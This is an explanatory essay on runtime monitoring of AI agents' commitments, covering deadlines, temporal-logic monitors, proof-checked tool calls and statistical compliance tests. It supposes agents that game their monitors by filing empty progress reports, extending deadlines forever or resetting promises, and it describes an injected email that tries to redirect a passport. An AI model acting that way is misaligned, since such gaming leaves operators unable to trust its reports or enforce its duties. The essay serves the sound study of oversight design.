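The implied deadline gives earlier requests more time. In an eight-hour session, a request from the first minute may wait almost eight hours, while one from the last minute must be answered within a minute. Some formulas also no longer express the intended requirement. G F check requires the agent to check the mailbox infinitely often on an infinite trace, but it is true of a finite run whenever the agent's last action is to check the mailbox, even if it never did so before.

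*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses finite-trace rules such as "every search must eventually be followed by a citation". While the agent runs, the framework checks each proposed tool call and can block one that would definitely break a rule. It waits until the run is over to check rules that require a later event. It then computes a compliance score, the weighted share of the rules that the run satisfied.

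In the paper's benchmark, an agent works through artificial procedures with a budget of 20 to 60 tool calls, depending on difficulty, so "eventually" means "within at most 60 calls". Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models with two kinds of enforcement. "Block-and-warn" blocks an offending call but lets it through if the model repeats it, while "soft-block" ends the run after three violations of the same rule. The table gives the average compliance scores, where 1 means the agent satisfied every rule.

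| Model | No enforcement | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five models, but soft-block lowered it for three. Elkoussy and Perez attribute the drop to soft-block ending the run, which leaves the model no chance to recover from its mistakes. When the end of the run is the deadline, a monitor that stops the agent also makes every open duty due immediately.

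The score can also serve as a reward in training. Elkoussy and Perez trained the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct with a reward based half on compliance. Its compliance on the benchmark rose from 0.562 to 0.775, and its share of correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2%. Rules that require a later event also work here, because the reward is given after the run ends. But the framework's standard set of rules has no timing constraints, so it would not cover EACH-24 as it stands.

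*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, in which each contract pairs an assumption about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee that the agent must provide if the assumption holds. A guarantee such as "after each refund, the agent eventually sends a confirmation" stays pending until the confirmation goes out. When the session is about to end, ContrAgent lists the pending guarantees and prompts the agent to fulfill them. Any guarantee still pending after this prompt counts as a failure.

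ContrAgent also supports a much tighter deadline, which requires the agent's next action to be a certain tool call. The monitor rejects any other action the agent proposes. Because this deadline is measured in actions, not hours, an agent that does nothing never reaches it, and the failure becomes clear only when the session ends.

On SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures in seven domains, Gemini 2.5 Flash alone completed 91% of the tasks that the procedures permit but correctly refused only 32% of those they forbid. With ContrAgent, the figures were 90% and 98%. Putting the procedure in the model's prompt instead gave 64% and 94%, and having a second language model judge each call gave 24% and 98%. These results support the use of temporal rules but provide little evidence about deadlines, because SOPBench tests whether an action is allowed given what came before it.

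Xiao and colleagues also replayed 4,464 recorded runs from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Claude 3.7 succeeded in all four attempts at 25% to 60% of the tasks, depending on the domain, but it never did so without breaking at least one rule. In most of its successful runs, it broke the rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn.

Neither framework's approach works directly for an agent that runs for months. The operator could treat each working day as a separate run, but EACH would then mean "answer every request by midnight". To make the rule fairer, the operator would have to carry open requests over to the next day, and would again need a deadline for each.

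### Whether the deadline changes the promise

An agent that keeps EACH-24 also keeps EACH, but an agent that answers one request after 25 hours breaks only EACH-24. The deadline therefore replaces the original promise with a stronger one, rather than making the original checkable. The monitor may report a breach when the agent has done everything it originally promised.

An operator who adds the deadline afterwards holds the agent to a promise it never made. This is less of a problem if the deadline is part of the commitment from the start. In most cases nobody wanted EACH in its literal sense, since it permits an answer in 300 years. An operator who wants to avoid false alarms can set a deadline so late that any answer after it would be useless, but will then discover real failures later.

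Deadlines are also difficult because the agent may not control how long its work takes. The model's provider may have an outage, or a manager may be slow to approve a payment. Henzinger's thesis discusses a similar argument, that program verification should leave out time because a program's speed depends on the hardware and the operating system, and a programmer whose program is too slow can use a faster machine. Henzinger replies that many systems work in surroundings whose speed nobody can adjust. Likewise, a user whose payment is due on Friday needs it made by then, whatever causes the delay.

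The operator can still separate the agent's delays from other people's by writing an assumption into the contract, as ContrAgent allows. But the assumption also needs a deadline. If the agent must pay within a day "provided that the manager eventually approves", a log can never show that the manager failed to approve, so it can never show that the agent was excused. If the condition is "provided that the manager approves within two days", the log can show whether it was met once the two days have passed.

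Sometimes nobody knows how long a task will take. An agent looking for the cause of an error in the accounts may need an hour or a month. A short deadline could lead it to name a cause before it has found one, and a long deadline would hide that it stopped looking on the second day. The operator can instead set deadlines for steps whose length is predictable, such as a progress report every Friday. The operator can then notice neglect without requiring the agent to find the cause by a set date. Meeting these deadlines doesn't establish that the agent will ever find the cause, and an agent could meet all of them by filing empty reports.

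### Deadlines that the agent can extend

An agent with a deadline can still put a task off forever if it may change the date. Suppose the office agent promises the report by Friday but may extend the deadline by a week whenever it gives notice in time. If it gives notice every Friday, it can go on forever without delivering the report or missing a deadline that is still in force.

The commitment "meet each deadline or extend it beforehand" is a safety property, since missing a Friday deadline without notice violates it. But keeping this commitment doesn't imply ONCE. The operator can now prove one kind of failure, a deadline missed without notice, but the agent can defer the task forever without breaking the commitment.

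Limiting only the length of each extension doesn't help, because the agent can ask for as many as it likes. Limiting only the number is better but leaves the final date open, because an extension can be any length. With both limits, the operator can calculate the latest possible date. If the original deadline is seven days away and the agent may extend it three times by at most seven days each, the report is due within 28 days. A simpler rule is to set a final date that no extension may pass.

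The monitor must also treat a renewed promise as a continuation of the old one. Otherwise, an agent could cancel "deliver the report by Friday", promise the same work again as "deliver the quarterly summary by next Friday", and reset its count of extensions to zero. One remedy is to treat a cancellation by the agent as a breach and let only the person who received the promise release the agent from it.

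### Time windows and reasonable times

Munindar Singh helped to found a tradition of formal models of commitments between software agents. In these models, a commitment has a debtor, a creditor, a condition that activates it and a result that fulfills it. If the debtor cancels the commitment, this normally counts as a violation, but the creditor can release the debtor without a violation.

Later models add a time window to the condition and another to the result. Suppose a seller commits to ship goods within five days of payment if the buyer pays within ten days of the offer. If the buyer doesn't pay in time, the commitment expires without a violation. If the buyer pays in time but the seller doesn't ship within five days, the seller has violated the commitment. With both windows, a log with reliable clock times is always enough to distinguish these cases. Without the payment window, an unpaid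 offer would stay open forever, and without the shipping window, the seller could leave a paid order unshipped forever without violating the commitment.

A deadline can also be an event rather than a clock time. In a logic of deadlines that Broersen developed with Frank Dignum, Virginia Dignum and John-Jules Meyer, an agent has to achieve something before a given condition comes true, and violates the obligation if the condition comes true first. For example, if an agent has to file a report before the books for the quarter close, a log in which the books close with no report filed shows a violation. But if the agent also closes the books, it can avoid a violation by leaving them open. An event therefore works as a deadline only if it is sure to happen and the agent can't postpone it.

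Contract law can supply a deadline when a promise has none. In the United States, section 2-309 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted in some form, does this for sales of goods. If the contract names no time for delivery or another action, the time is a "reasonable time", which depends on the nature, purpose and circumstances of the action. A seller who promised delivery without a date therefore can't defend endless delay by pointing out that delivery is still possible.

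A monitor can't calculate a reasonable time from the log alone. The time depends on the goods, so it differs between fresh fish and a ship, and the parties may learn the exact limit only when a court decides. The official comment on the section reduces this uncertainty by saying that good faith requires a party to notify the other before treating the contract as broken because a reasonable time has run out. If both sides let the time pass in silence, their conduct may extend it.

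An operator could adopt the same procedure for the office agent. When a duty without a date has been open for a week, the monitor alerts the operator, who notifies the agent in writing that the report is due on Friday. The notice and its date go into the log, and from then on the duty is as easy to check as any other with a deadline. Until the operator sends the notice, the log can show only how long the duty has been open.

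## The view that knowledge of the agent can replace a deadline

A request that has been open for three years doesn't refute EACH, because the agent might still answer it. This reasoning treats the agent as a black box that could do anything next. If the operator knows more, for instance that the agent has crashed and can't restart, they can conclude today that no answer will come, without having set a deadline.

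On this view, the operator keeps the word "eventually" in the commitment and uses knowledge of the agent to rule out continuations of the record that the agent can't produce. If that knowledge is correct, any breach inferred from it is a breach of the original commitment, whereas an agent that misses a deadline may still do what it promised later. In the simplest case, the agent's setup gives it no way to act later, so it can't keep a promise to do so.

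### Ruling out continuations

In *On Relative and Probabilistic Finite Counterability*, Kupferman and Vardi (2015) describe a system K as a finite graph of states, with arrows for the moves it can make between them. (This is Gal Vardi, not Moshe Vardi, who coauthored the 2001 paper on bad prefixes.) A log of K is a *K-bad prefix* for a commitment if K cannot continue it into a trace that keeps the commitment. In their example, some sequence of inputs leads a system into an error state in which it stops responding. If a request is open at that point, the log is not a bad prefix for EACH in the ordinary sense, but it is a K-bad prefix because K cannot continue it in a way that answers the request.

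Henzinger's notion of safety relative to an assumption also applies here, where the assumption is that the trace comes from K. For a given commitment, Kupferman and Vardi show that the length of the shortest K-bad prefix grows at most in proportion to the size of the graph.

*Monitorability Under Assumptions* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2020) replaces the system with an assumption A, which can be any set of traces. A log refutes a commitment under A if every continuation that A allows breaks the commitment, and confirms it if every such continuation keeps it. The commitment is monitorable under A if every log that A allows can be extended to a log, also allowed by A, that refutes or confirms it. With no assumption, this is the same as BLS monitorability.

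Their example makes EACH refutable. Suppose the office agent can hold only one open request. If a second request arrives before the agent has answered the first, the agent hangs and never answers again. Two requests in a row then refute EACH. Two requests can follow any log, so a verdict always remains possible and EACH is monitorable under this assumption.

But some breaches still can't be detected under this assumption. If a single request arrives and the agent then does nothing forever, a late answer remains possible after every log. EACH has become BLS monitorable relative to A, but it is still not a safety property relative to A.

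### An agent that repeats a state

A stronger assumption makes every breach detectable. Suppose the agent has N possible states, and its current state determines what it does next. It receives a request and no further input.

1. After N steps, the agent has passed through N + 1 states, counting the one it started in.
2. Only N of these can be different, so the agent has been in some state twice.
3. Because the state determines what comes next, the agent will repeat the steps between the two visits forever.
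4. If none of the first N steps was an answer, none of the repeated steps will be one either.

Under this assumption, a log of N steps without an answer therefore refutes EACH. N works like a deadline, but no agent that fits the assumption can answer after N steps, so the monitor never raises a false alarm.

But N is usually enormous. An agent with 40 bits of memory has about a trillion states, so at a million steps per second the monitor would have to wait about 13 days. With 60 bits, the wait is more than 36,000 years. A monitor with access to the agent's full state does much better, because it can report a breach as soon as a state repeats, without knowing N. For example, the agent has completed a loop if it searches the archive, finds nothing, refreshes the index and returns to the exact state in which it began the search.

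In 2002, Armin Biere, Cyrille Artho and Viktor Schuppan used the same idea to translate liveness checking into safety checking. Their method applies to model checking, which examines all the runs of a finite-state program before deployment. For EACH, the translated program may save a copy of its current state once, at any moment when a request is open. It signals an error if it returns to the saved state without answering the request in between. The original program can leave a request unanswered forever exactly when the translated program can signal this error. Never signaling an error is a safety property, so a tool that can only search for finite violations can check EACH. The translated program needs memory for a second copy of the state.

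### When a repetition proves little

If the program receives inputs, a model checker can conclude from a loop that *some* run breaks EACH, namely the one in which the same inputs keep coming. A monitor can't conclude from a loop that the run it is observing breaks EACH, because the next email may take the agent out of the loop. It can refute EACH only if the agent is stuck whatever arrives, as in Kupferman and Vardi's error state.

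The log may also omit part of the agent's state. If it shows the agent searching the archive twice in the same way, the agent may still be keeping a private count of its attempts and be about to ask a colleague after the third. Kupferman and Vardi exclude this possibility by assuming that different states always look different in the log. Bollig gives an example in which an internal error changes nothing that the observer can see, so no log can distinguish a faulty run from a sound one. In another of Bollig's examples, a visible signal always follows the error but can take any number of steps to appear, so its absence so far doesn't rule out an error.

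Assumptions about how the hidden part behaves can compensate for some of this. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) develops monitors that use such assumptions for systems running in continuous time.

Language-model agents cause two further problems. Such an agent usually adds each step to the text it works from, so its full state changes even when it repeats the same failing tool call for the hundredth time. Many agents also sample their outputs at random. If an agent has a 1% chance of leaving a loop on each pass, the chance that it is still looping after 1,000 passes is only about 0.004%, but however many passes it has made, it could still leave the loop and answer.

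### A countdown that the agent must publish

The agent can supply the missing knowledge itself. Suppose it promises that every day at noon, until it delivers the report, it will publish a natural number smaller than the one before. If a noon passes with neither a report nor a smaller number, the breach is visible, so this commitment is a safety property. As with deadlines, the log needs a clock that keeps running. The commitment also implies ONCE, because no sequence of natural numbers decreases forever, and an agent that keeps the commitment must therefore eventually deliver.

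If the contract sets the starting value at 7, the countdown is a deadline. The contract can avoid fixing a deadline by starting from an *ordinal*. The ordinals continue past the natural numbers with ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω·2, and later ω·3. The ordinal ω² comes after all of these multiples of ω. Every ordinal below ω² has the form ω·k + n, where k and n are natural numbers. Of two such ordinals, the one with the larger k is larger, and if the values of k are equal, the one with the larger n is larger.

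Starting from ω, the agent may publish any natural number on the first day, since all of them are smaller than ω. The agent can choose a number large enough to take it past any date, so the contract sets no deadline. The contract still rules out endless delay, because the agent has to count down from the number it chose.

The same holds for larger starting values. In an endless countdown through ordinals of the form ω·k + n, k could fall only finitely many times. After its last fall, n would have to decrease every day forever, which is impossible.

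This helps with tasks whose length nobody knows in advance, such as finding the cause of an error in the accounts. Suppose the agent must go through all the ledgers and then report what it found. It doesn't yet know how many ledgers there are or how many pages each has, so the contract starts at ω².

| Day | What the agent knows | Published value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 12 ledgers | ω·12 |
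| 2 | The first ledger has 40 pages | ω·11 + 40 |
| 3 | It has checked one page | ω·11 + 39 |
| 42 | It has finished the first ledger | ω·11 |
| 43 | The second ledger has 9 pages | ω·10 + 9 |

Deadline extensions can be described in the same way. A report due in seven days, with three extensions of any length allowed, corresponds to a countdown from ω·3 + 7. An operator who limits the number of extensions but not their length therefore sets no final date, but still rules out endless delay.

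For EACH, the agent can run a separate countdown for each open request. The result is a safety property that implies EACH.

The countdown has two drawbacks. It is stronger than ONCE, since an agent that delivers the report without ever publishing a number satisfies ONCE but violates the countdown. The agent can also choose 10¹⁰⁰ as its first number, though the operator then learns that day that the agent has claimed an absurd amount of time, and can object.

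Computer scientists use the same device to prove that programs stop. A *ranking function* assigns a natural number or an ordinal to each state of a program so that the value falls at every step. Alan Turing described the method in 1949, with an example that used ordinals. Every program that is certain to stop has a ranking function, because we can assign each state the smallest ordinal greater than those of all its possible next states. This construction fails only if the program has an endless run.

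An agent that is certain to deliver, whatever inputs it receives, could in principle count down from some ordinal, though it may not know which one. An agent that has to wait for a manager's approval is not certain to deliver. The well-founded reply to the procrastination paradox also relies on counting down, and publishing the count lets a monitor check it.

### Proofs checked before the agent acts

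An operator who knows little about the agent can instead restrict what it is able to do. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) require the agent to prove that each tool call is safe. The parties agree on clauses that must hold at every instant, and on models that describe everything each tool might do. A program called the Airlock stands between the agent and the tools. For each call, it works out what the agent must prove, checks the proof, and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

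The statement covers every state that satisfies the clauses and fits what the agent can see. From each of these states, the tool's model must allow the call, and every state that could arise during the call under that model must satisfy the clauses.

In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent arranges a three-night trip and a visa for a family. It may commit at most 2,000 euros, book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7, and send the passport only to the consulate. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the booking fails because the agent can't prove that the hotel has the required rating. An attacker then emails the agent, asking it to send the passport to another address, and that call fails because the agent can't prove that the address is the consulate's. The Airlock blocks both calls without detecting the conflict of interest or the attack.

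Ciliberto and colleagues use "delayed obligation" to mean the statement that a call will still be safe after up to n of the Airlock's own control steps, not a duty that the agent may put off. The world can change while the agent prepares a proof and the Airlock checks it, and the Airlock keeps running these steps during that time to maintain the contract.

Suppose a hotel costs 880 euros, the price can rise by at most 2 euros per control step but stays fixed during the call, and 890 euros remain in the budget. The agent can prove the delayed obligation for n = 5, since the price will be at most 890, but not for n = 6, when the price might reach 892. A larger n gives the agent more time to find a proof but makes the statement harder to prove. If the call hasn't started within n steps, the request expires.

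The main theorem states that, from the moment the contract starts until it closes, the protection the parties specified holds in the world at every instant, whatever the agent does. It rests on seven assumptions:

- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The models cover everything the tools and outside events can do during a call.
- The control steps start the contract in a compliant state and keep it compliant.
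- The Airlock runs as specified.
- Its records describe the world correctly.
- The clauses, applied to correct records, imply the protection the parties specified.
- The agent can affect the world only through the Airlock.

None of these assumes anything about the agent's intentions or reasoning. The last one concerns its sandbox. The paper comes with a formal version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It reports no experiments and leaves open how often agents would find the proofs in time and how much useful work they would complete.

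Asking the agent for a proof also extends what a monitor can enforce. Because of the halting problem, no monitor can recognize by itself every program that would run forever, but an Airlock could require a proof that the program stops, such as a ranking function. It would block some harmless programs for which the agent couldn't find a proof.

The guarantees don't extend to ONCE or EACH. Ciliberto and colleagues say that these guarantees are safety properties and that the system doesn't ensure progress. In the travel contract, the agency has an incentive to finish because it receives 300 euros once its agent proves that the trip is booked and the visa granted. If the agent does nothing, the contract ends after 30 days with a refund. The theorem ensures only that the Airlock starts either the payment or the termination by the deadline. An operator could probably replace the date in the clauses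 with a countdown, so that the Airlock would end the contract when the agent failed to publish a smaller number, but this would also lead to a refund without a finished trip.

### What supports the assumption

Unlike a verdict that holds for all continuations, a verdict that depends on an assumption about the agent may need revision. Suppose the monitor has reported a breach of EACH because two requests arrived in a row and the agent is assumed to hang in that case. If the agent then answers, the assumption was false and the monitor has to withdraw its verdict.

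An assumption about the agent is also a set of traces, so the distinction between safety and liveness applies to it too. "After two unanswered requests in a row, the agent never answers again" is a safety property, which a later answer would refute and no log can confirm. A log can also refute the assumption that the agent is deterministic and has at most N states, by showing an answer after N silent steps. But if the operator assumes only that the number of states is finite, no log can refute this, because some larger number would always fit. The model behind the Airlock can be refuted by a hotel that charges more than it allows, but even a thousand correct charges would not confirm it.

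Henzinger and Saraç prove that every commitment becomes a safety property under some liveness assumption, and they show how to construct an assumption that can't be weakened any further. Because this assumption is a liveness property, no log can refute it. For the commitment that some event happen infinitely often, the construction returns the commitment itself. It does the same for EACH, so an operator would have to assume that the agent answers every request, which is what the operator wanted to check. Useful knowledge of the agent therefore has to come from another source.

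More knowledge can make a verdict impossible. A finite record can refute the combination of NEVER and EACH only if it contains an unapproved payment. If the operator learns that the agent can't make such a payment, no finite record can refute the combination, and only EACH remains in question. Henzinger and Saraç give an example with this structure. They also show that more knowledge can't undo relative safety. If every breach shows up in a finite record under one assumption, every breach still does under a stronger one.

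Two auditors with different assumptions can reach opposite verdicts from the same log. Suppose the agent has just received an update. One auditor believes that updated agents never stop answering, and concludes that the agent will keep EACH. The other believes that they all eventually stop while requests keep arriving, and concludes that it will break EACH. Someone who knows only that one of the auditors is right can't reach a verdict from any log, since even a long series of answers is consistent with both beliefs.

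A second monitor can sometimes check the assumption. Suppose that payments must never outnumber approvals, and approvals must never outnumber invoices. A single monitor needs two counters to check this. If the accounts department already checks approvals against invoices, the agent's monitor can assume that part holds and needs only one counter. This works because the assumption is a safety property that someone is monitoring, so the operator will learn if it fails.

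The operator could also study the agent's code. With a complete and accurate model of the agent, model checking can show before deployment, without a log, whether the agent will always keep EACH. A log is useful when the model leaves questions open, for example when the operator knows that an error state exists but not whether the inputs will ever lead the agent there. Operators of language-model agents seldom know even that much. They mostly learn from testing how often the agent answers, and that frequency doesn't rule out any continuation of the log.

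## The view that checks should be statistical

Suppose one agent has answered 999 of its last 1,000 requests and another only 600. Neither log settles EACH, but most operators would rather depend on the first agent. On the statistical view, a monitor should use such evidence and give verdicts that have a small, known chance of error.

### A probability in the promise or in the verdict

The view combines two proposals that an operator can adopt separately. One changes the commitment, so that the agent promises to answer 95% of requests within 24 hours instead of all of them. The other keeps commitments such as NEVER and ONCE but changes the verdict, so that the monitor reports a breach as probable rather than proven.

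A promise about 95% of requests is ambiguous. If it covers the requests of each calendar month, the operator can check it without statistics, by counting in a log that runs one day past the end of the month. If it concerns the long-run share of all requests, no log can refute or confirm it, just as with the long-run average wait. It may also mean that each request has at least a 95% chance of an answer in time. No log strictly refutes this either, since an agent with that chance could still be late a hundred times in a row. But this is so improbable that a hundred late answers in a row would be strong evidence against the promise.

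### What a statistical verdict means

A statistical test consists of a claim and a rule, fixed in advance, for rejecting the claim. Its error rate is the highest probability that the rule rejects the claim when the claim is true. The chance that a particular rejection is right also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand, so an error rate of 5% doesn't mean that this chance is 95%.

Suppose the operator tests the office agent in 300 independent runs, each with the same chance p of an unapproved payment, and sees none. If p were 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The operator can therefore reject the claim that p is 1% or more, with an error rate below 5%. Solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives the exact 95% upper bound on p, 0.99%. For n clean runs, the bound is roughly 3/n.

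This result doesn't confirm NEVER, because a breach rate of 0.9% is also consistent with the 300 clean runs. At that rate, the agent would have about a 60% chance of making at least one unapproved payment in its next 100 runs. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean runs, and no number of runs would lower it to zero. The result does support a weaker commitment. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* suggests specifications such as "the probability of accessing data without prior authentication is less than 0.01", and 300 clean runs are just enough to support a rule with that bound. Only one study in that survey deals with probabilistic safety.

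### Why repeated looks need a sequential test

The calculation assumes that the operator chose the number of runs beforehand. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) write in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that teams often watch a dashboard instead and release the agent when the number looks good. Each look adds another chance of error. If an operator tests each week's new data with an error rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. In an experiment in *Who Drifted* (2026), a common test repeated on the most recent data raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged data streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

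A sequential test keeps its error rate no matter how often the operator checks the data. Bhardwaj and colleagues use one based on betting. Here is that test applied to the promise that each request has at most a 5% chance of a late answer, given everything that happened before it.

1. The monitor starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets on each request.
2. A late answer multiplies the capital by 4, and an answer in time multiplies it by 16/19, or about 0.84.
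3. The monitor reports a breach as soon as the capital reaches 20.

In general, the monitor multiplies its capital by 1 + λ(y − p₀), where y is 1 for a late answer and 0 otherwise, p₀ is the promised limit and λ sets the size of the bet. The example uses p₀ = 0.05 and λ = 60/19. The table shows a short log.

| Request | Answer | Capital afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | late | 4.00 |
| 2 | in time | 3.37 |
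| 3 | in time | 2.84 |
| 4 | late | 11.35 |
| 5 | late | 45.39, breach reported |

If the agent keeps its promise, the bets are at best fair, because 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 16/19 = 1. The average capital then never exceeds 1. Suppose the monitor stops betting when its capital reaches 20, and let q be the probability that this ever happens. The average capital is at least 20q, so q is at most 1/20. The monitor therefore has at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, even if it watches forever. For an error rate of α, the threshold is 1/α. This bound is Ville's inequality, and statisticians call the capital an *e-process*.

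A badly chosen bet makes the test slower but not less reliable. Bhardwaj and colleagues used the same method in the other direction, to certify that an agent's success rate is above a threshold. Depending on the bet, certification took an average of 15 to 404 tasks, while the rate of false certificates stayed below 5%. The bet in the example is best if the true rate of late answers is 20%. An operator with no particular rate in mind can divide the capital among several bets.

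### A report that has not arrived

Now suppose the developer claims that on each day until the report is delivered, the office agent has at least a 10% chance of delivering it. If that is true, the chance of 28 days without delivery is at most 0.9²⁸, or 5.2%, and the chance of 29 is at most 4.7%, so the operator can reject the claim after 29 days without delivery with an error rate below 5%. Checking the log every day does not raise the error rate, because the rule can reject the claim only on day 29. The betting test also rejects the claim on day 29 if the monitor bets all its capital each day that the report will not arrive. Each day without delivery multiplies the capital by 1/0.9, and the capital first exceeds 20 on day 29.

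The 29 silent days count only against the developer's figure of 10%, because the agent can still keep ONCE. Rejecting a claim of at least 1% a day would take 299 silent days. A claim only that the daily chance is constant and positive can't be rejected, because any number of silent days is likely if the chance is small enough.

An agent's chance of delivering can also shrink over time and still add up to certainty. Suppose it is 1/(t + 1) on day t, so 1/2 on the first day, 1/3 on the second and so on. The chance that the report is still missing after n days is

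1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1).

The chance that the report is still missing approaches zero as the days pass, so the agent eventually delivers with probability 1. But the expected delay in days is the sum of these chances after 0, 1, 2 and more days, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. If the agent has not delivered after 99 days, there is an even chance that it will not deliver in the next 100.

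For this exact schedule, 20 silent days would be grounds for rejection, since they have a probability of only 1/21. But the claim "the agent eventually delivers, with probability 1" doesn't specify a schedule. If the daily chance is 1/(t + k) for some whole number k, the agent still delivers with probability 1, and the chance of n silent days is k/(n + k). With k = 19,000, the agent has a 95% chance of staying silent for 1,000 days, so a test that rejects the claim after 1,000 silent days would wrongly reject it 95% of the time. A test with a longer cutoff has the same problem when k is large enough. Watching many copies of the agent doesn't help, because with a large enough k, all of them will probably stay silent for as long as the operator watches.

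The claim can't be confirmed either. Suppose an agent delivers on the first day in all but one in a billion runs, and never delivers in that one. The claim is false for this agent, but no realistic number of runs would distinguish the agent from one that always delivers. For any larger number of runs, the same problem arises with an agent that fails more rarely.

### Safety and liveness for probabilities

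*Probably Safe or Live* (Katoen, Song and Zhang, 2014) extends the definitions of safety and liveness to claims about probabilities. It replaces the single trace with a tree of everything the agent might do, with a probability on each branch. A claim is a safety property if every tree that violates it has a finite part, cut off at some depth, that cannot be extended to a tree that satisfies the claim. It is a liveness property if every finite part can be extended to a tree that satisfies it. As with traces, every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

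"The agent eventually delivers with probability at least 0.5" is a liveness property in this sense. "The probability that the agent ever pays without approval is at most 0.5" is a safety property, because in any violation the probability of an unapproved payment by some day already exceeds 0.5. If "at most 0.5" is changed to "less than 0.5", it is no longer a safety property. In an example adapted from the paper, each day the agent pays without approval with probability 0.4, quits with probability 0.4 and otherwise waits until the next day. The probability of an unapproved payment is 0.4 by the first day, 0.48 by the second and 0.496 by the third. The probability that one ever happens is exactly 0.5, which violates the commitment, but the probability by any given day is below 0.5, so no finite part of the tree shows the violation.

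A finite part of a tree gives the exact probability of every branch in it, whereas a log records only one path. To learn about the tree, the operator needs many runs and a statistical test. Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, determine which claims such tests can establish if the runs are independent and all follow the same probabilities. They call a claim verifiable if, for every error rate, some method keeps the chance of wrongly accepting the claim below that rate and, if the claim is true, accepts it with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of runs grows. A claim is refutable if its negation is verifiable.

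Genin and Kelly prove that the verifiable claims are exactly the open sets, as with confirmation from a log, but the sets now contain probability distributions instead of traces. Two distributions are close if they assign nearly the same probabilities to outcomes that finite observation can decide. "The breach rate is below 1%" is open and therefore verifiable, because if a rate is below 1%, rates close enough to it are too. "The breach rate is exactly zero" is refutable but not verifiable, because there are positive rates arbitrarily close to zero. Genin and Kelly's example of a refutable but unverifiable claim is that a coin is exactly fair.

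Their proof also allows repeated looks in another way, by dividing the total error rate among all sample sizes n in proportion to 1/n². For a total of 5%, the first look gets 3.04%, the second 0.76% and the third 0.34%. The shares never add up to more than 5%, however many looks follow.

"The agent eventually delivers, with probability 1" is neither open nor closed. Every distribution that satisfies it has others nearby that give a tiny probability to never delivering, and each of those has others nearby that deliver very late instead. The claim and its negation are both dense, as EACH and its negation are among traces. Another theorem of Genin and Kelly implies that if the operator keeps adding runs and watching them for longer, some method will settle on "the agent may never deliver" whenever that is true, but no method can do the same for the opposite claim.

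### Agents with a finite number of states

Stronger verdicts are possible if the agent behaves like a *finite Markov chain*, a system with finitely many states in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. Kupferman and Vardi use this idea to define a probabilistic kind of bad prefix, a log after which a random continuation keeps the commitment with probability 0. In their example, a system must eventually stop allocating memory, but it reaches a state in which every request leads to an allocation. It could still comply if requests stopped arriving permanently. But if each step has a fixed positive chance of bringing a request, the probability of that is 0.

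They prove that in a finite chain, a random trace that breaks a commitment has such a prefix with probability 1. This holds for every commitment that a standard automaton for infinite traces can express, including all those in LTL. The exact probabilities don't matter as long as each possible move has a positive probability that doesn't change over time.

Suppose requests and answers follow each other at random with fixed positive chances. Infinitely many answers then occur with probability 1, so EACH almost surely holds after any log, even one with three years of unanswered requests. The assumption of fixed positive chances already implies that the agent will keep answering. If the chance can change, a positive chance every day does not guarantee that the agent will ever deliver. An agent that delivers with probability 1/(t + 1)² on day t has a probability of (n + 2)/(2n + 2) of staying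 silent for the first n days. This probability approaches 1/2 as n grows, so the agent has a 1/2 chance of never delivering.

Sistla and colleagues studied monitors that see only signals that depend on the system's states, not the states themselves. Following their work, *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains* (2015) calls a system monitorable if, for every error rate above zero, some monitor can separate good runs from bad ones with that error rate. If the operator knows the system's probabilities, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the system is monitorable. The system isn't monitorable if, for example, a stuck agent and a working one produce the same signals with the same probabilities.

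An operator who can see the states and restart the agent needs less knowledge. *Online Monitoring ω-Regular Properties in Unknown Markov Chains* (2020), by Esparza and colleagues, designs monitors for finite chains whose size and probabilities are unknown. The monitor restarts the system when a run looks bad. If a run has a positive chance of keeping the commitment, then with probability 1 the monitor restarts only finitely often, and the last run keeps the commitment. However, the operator never learns which restart was the last. Restarting also doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as the emails an office agent has sent.

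Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, adds a measure of confidence. He cites Bauer and colleagues, who counted 43 of 97 formulas in a collection of common specifications on which ordinary monitors could never reach a verdict. His monitor reaches one by assuming that the agent will keep moving among the states it is now circling through. If a request is open and none of these states contains an answer, the verdict on EACH is "false".

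The verdict is wrong only if the agent has a way out that it has not yet taken. Suppose every possible move has a probability of at least p, and the agent has left each state in its circle at least m times. Fischer proves that the log is then at least (1/(1 − p))ᵐ times as likely if no way out exists as if one does. With p = 0.1 and m = 29, the ratio is at least 21, and with p = 0.01 and m = 300, it is at least 20. This is the same calculation as in the earlier examples. The ratio compares two explanations of the log and isn't an error rate.

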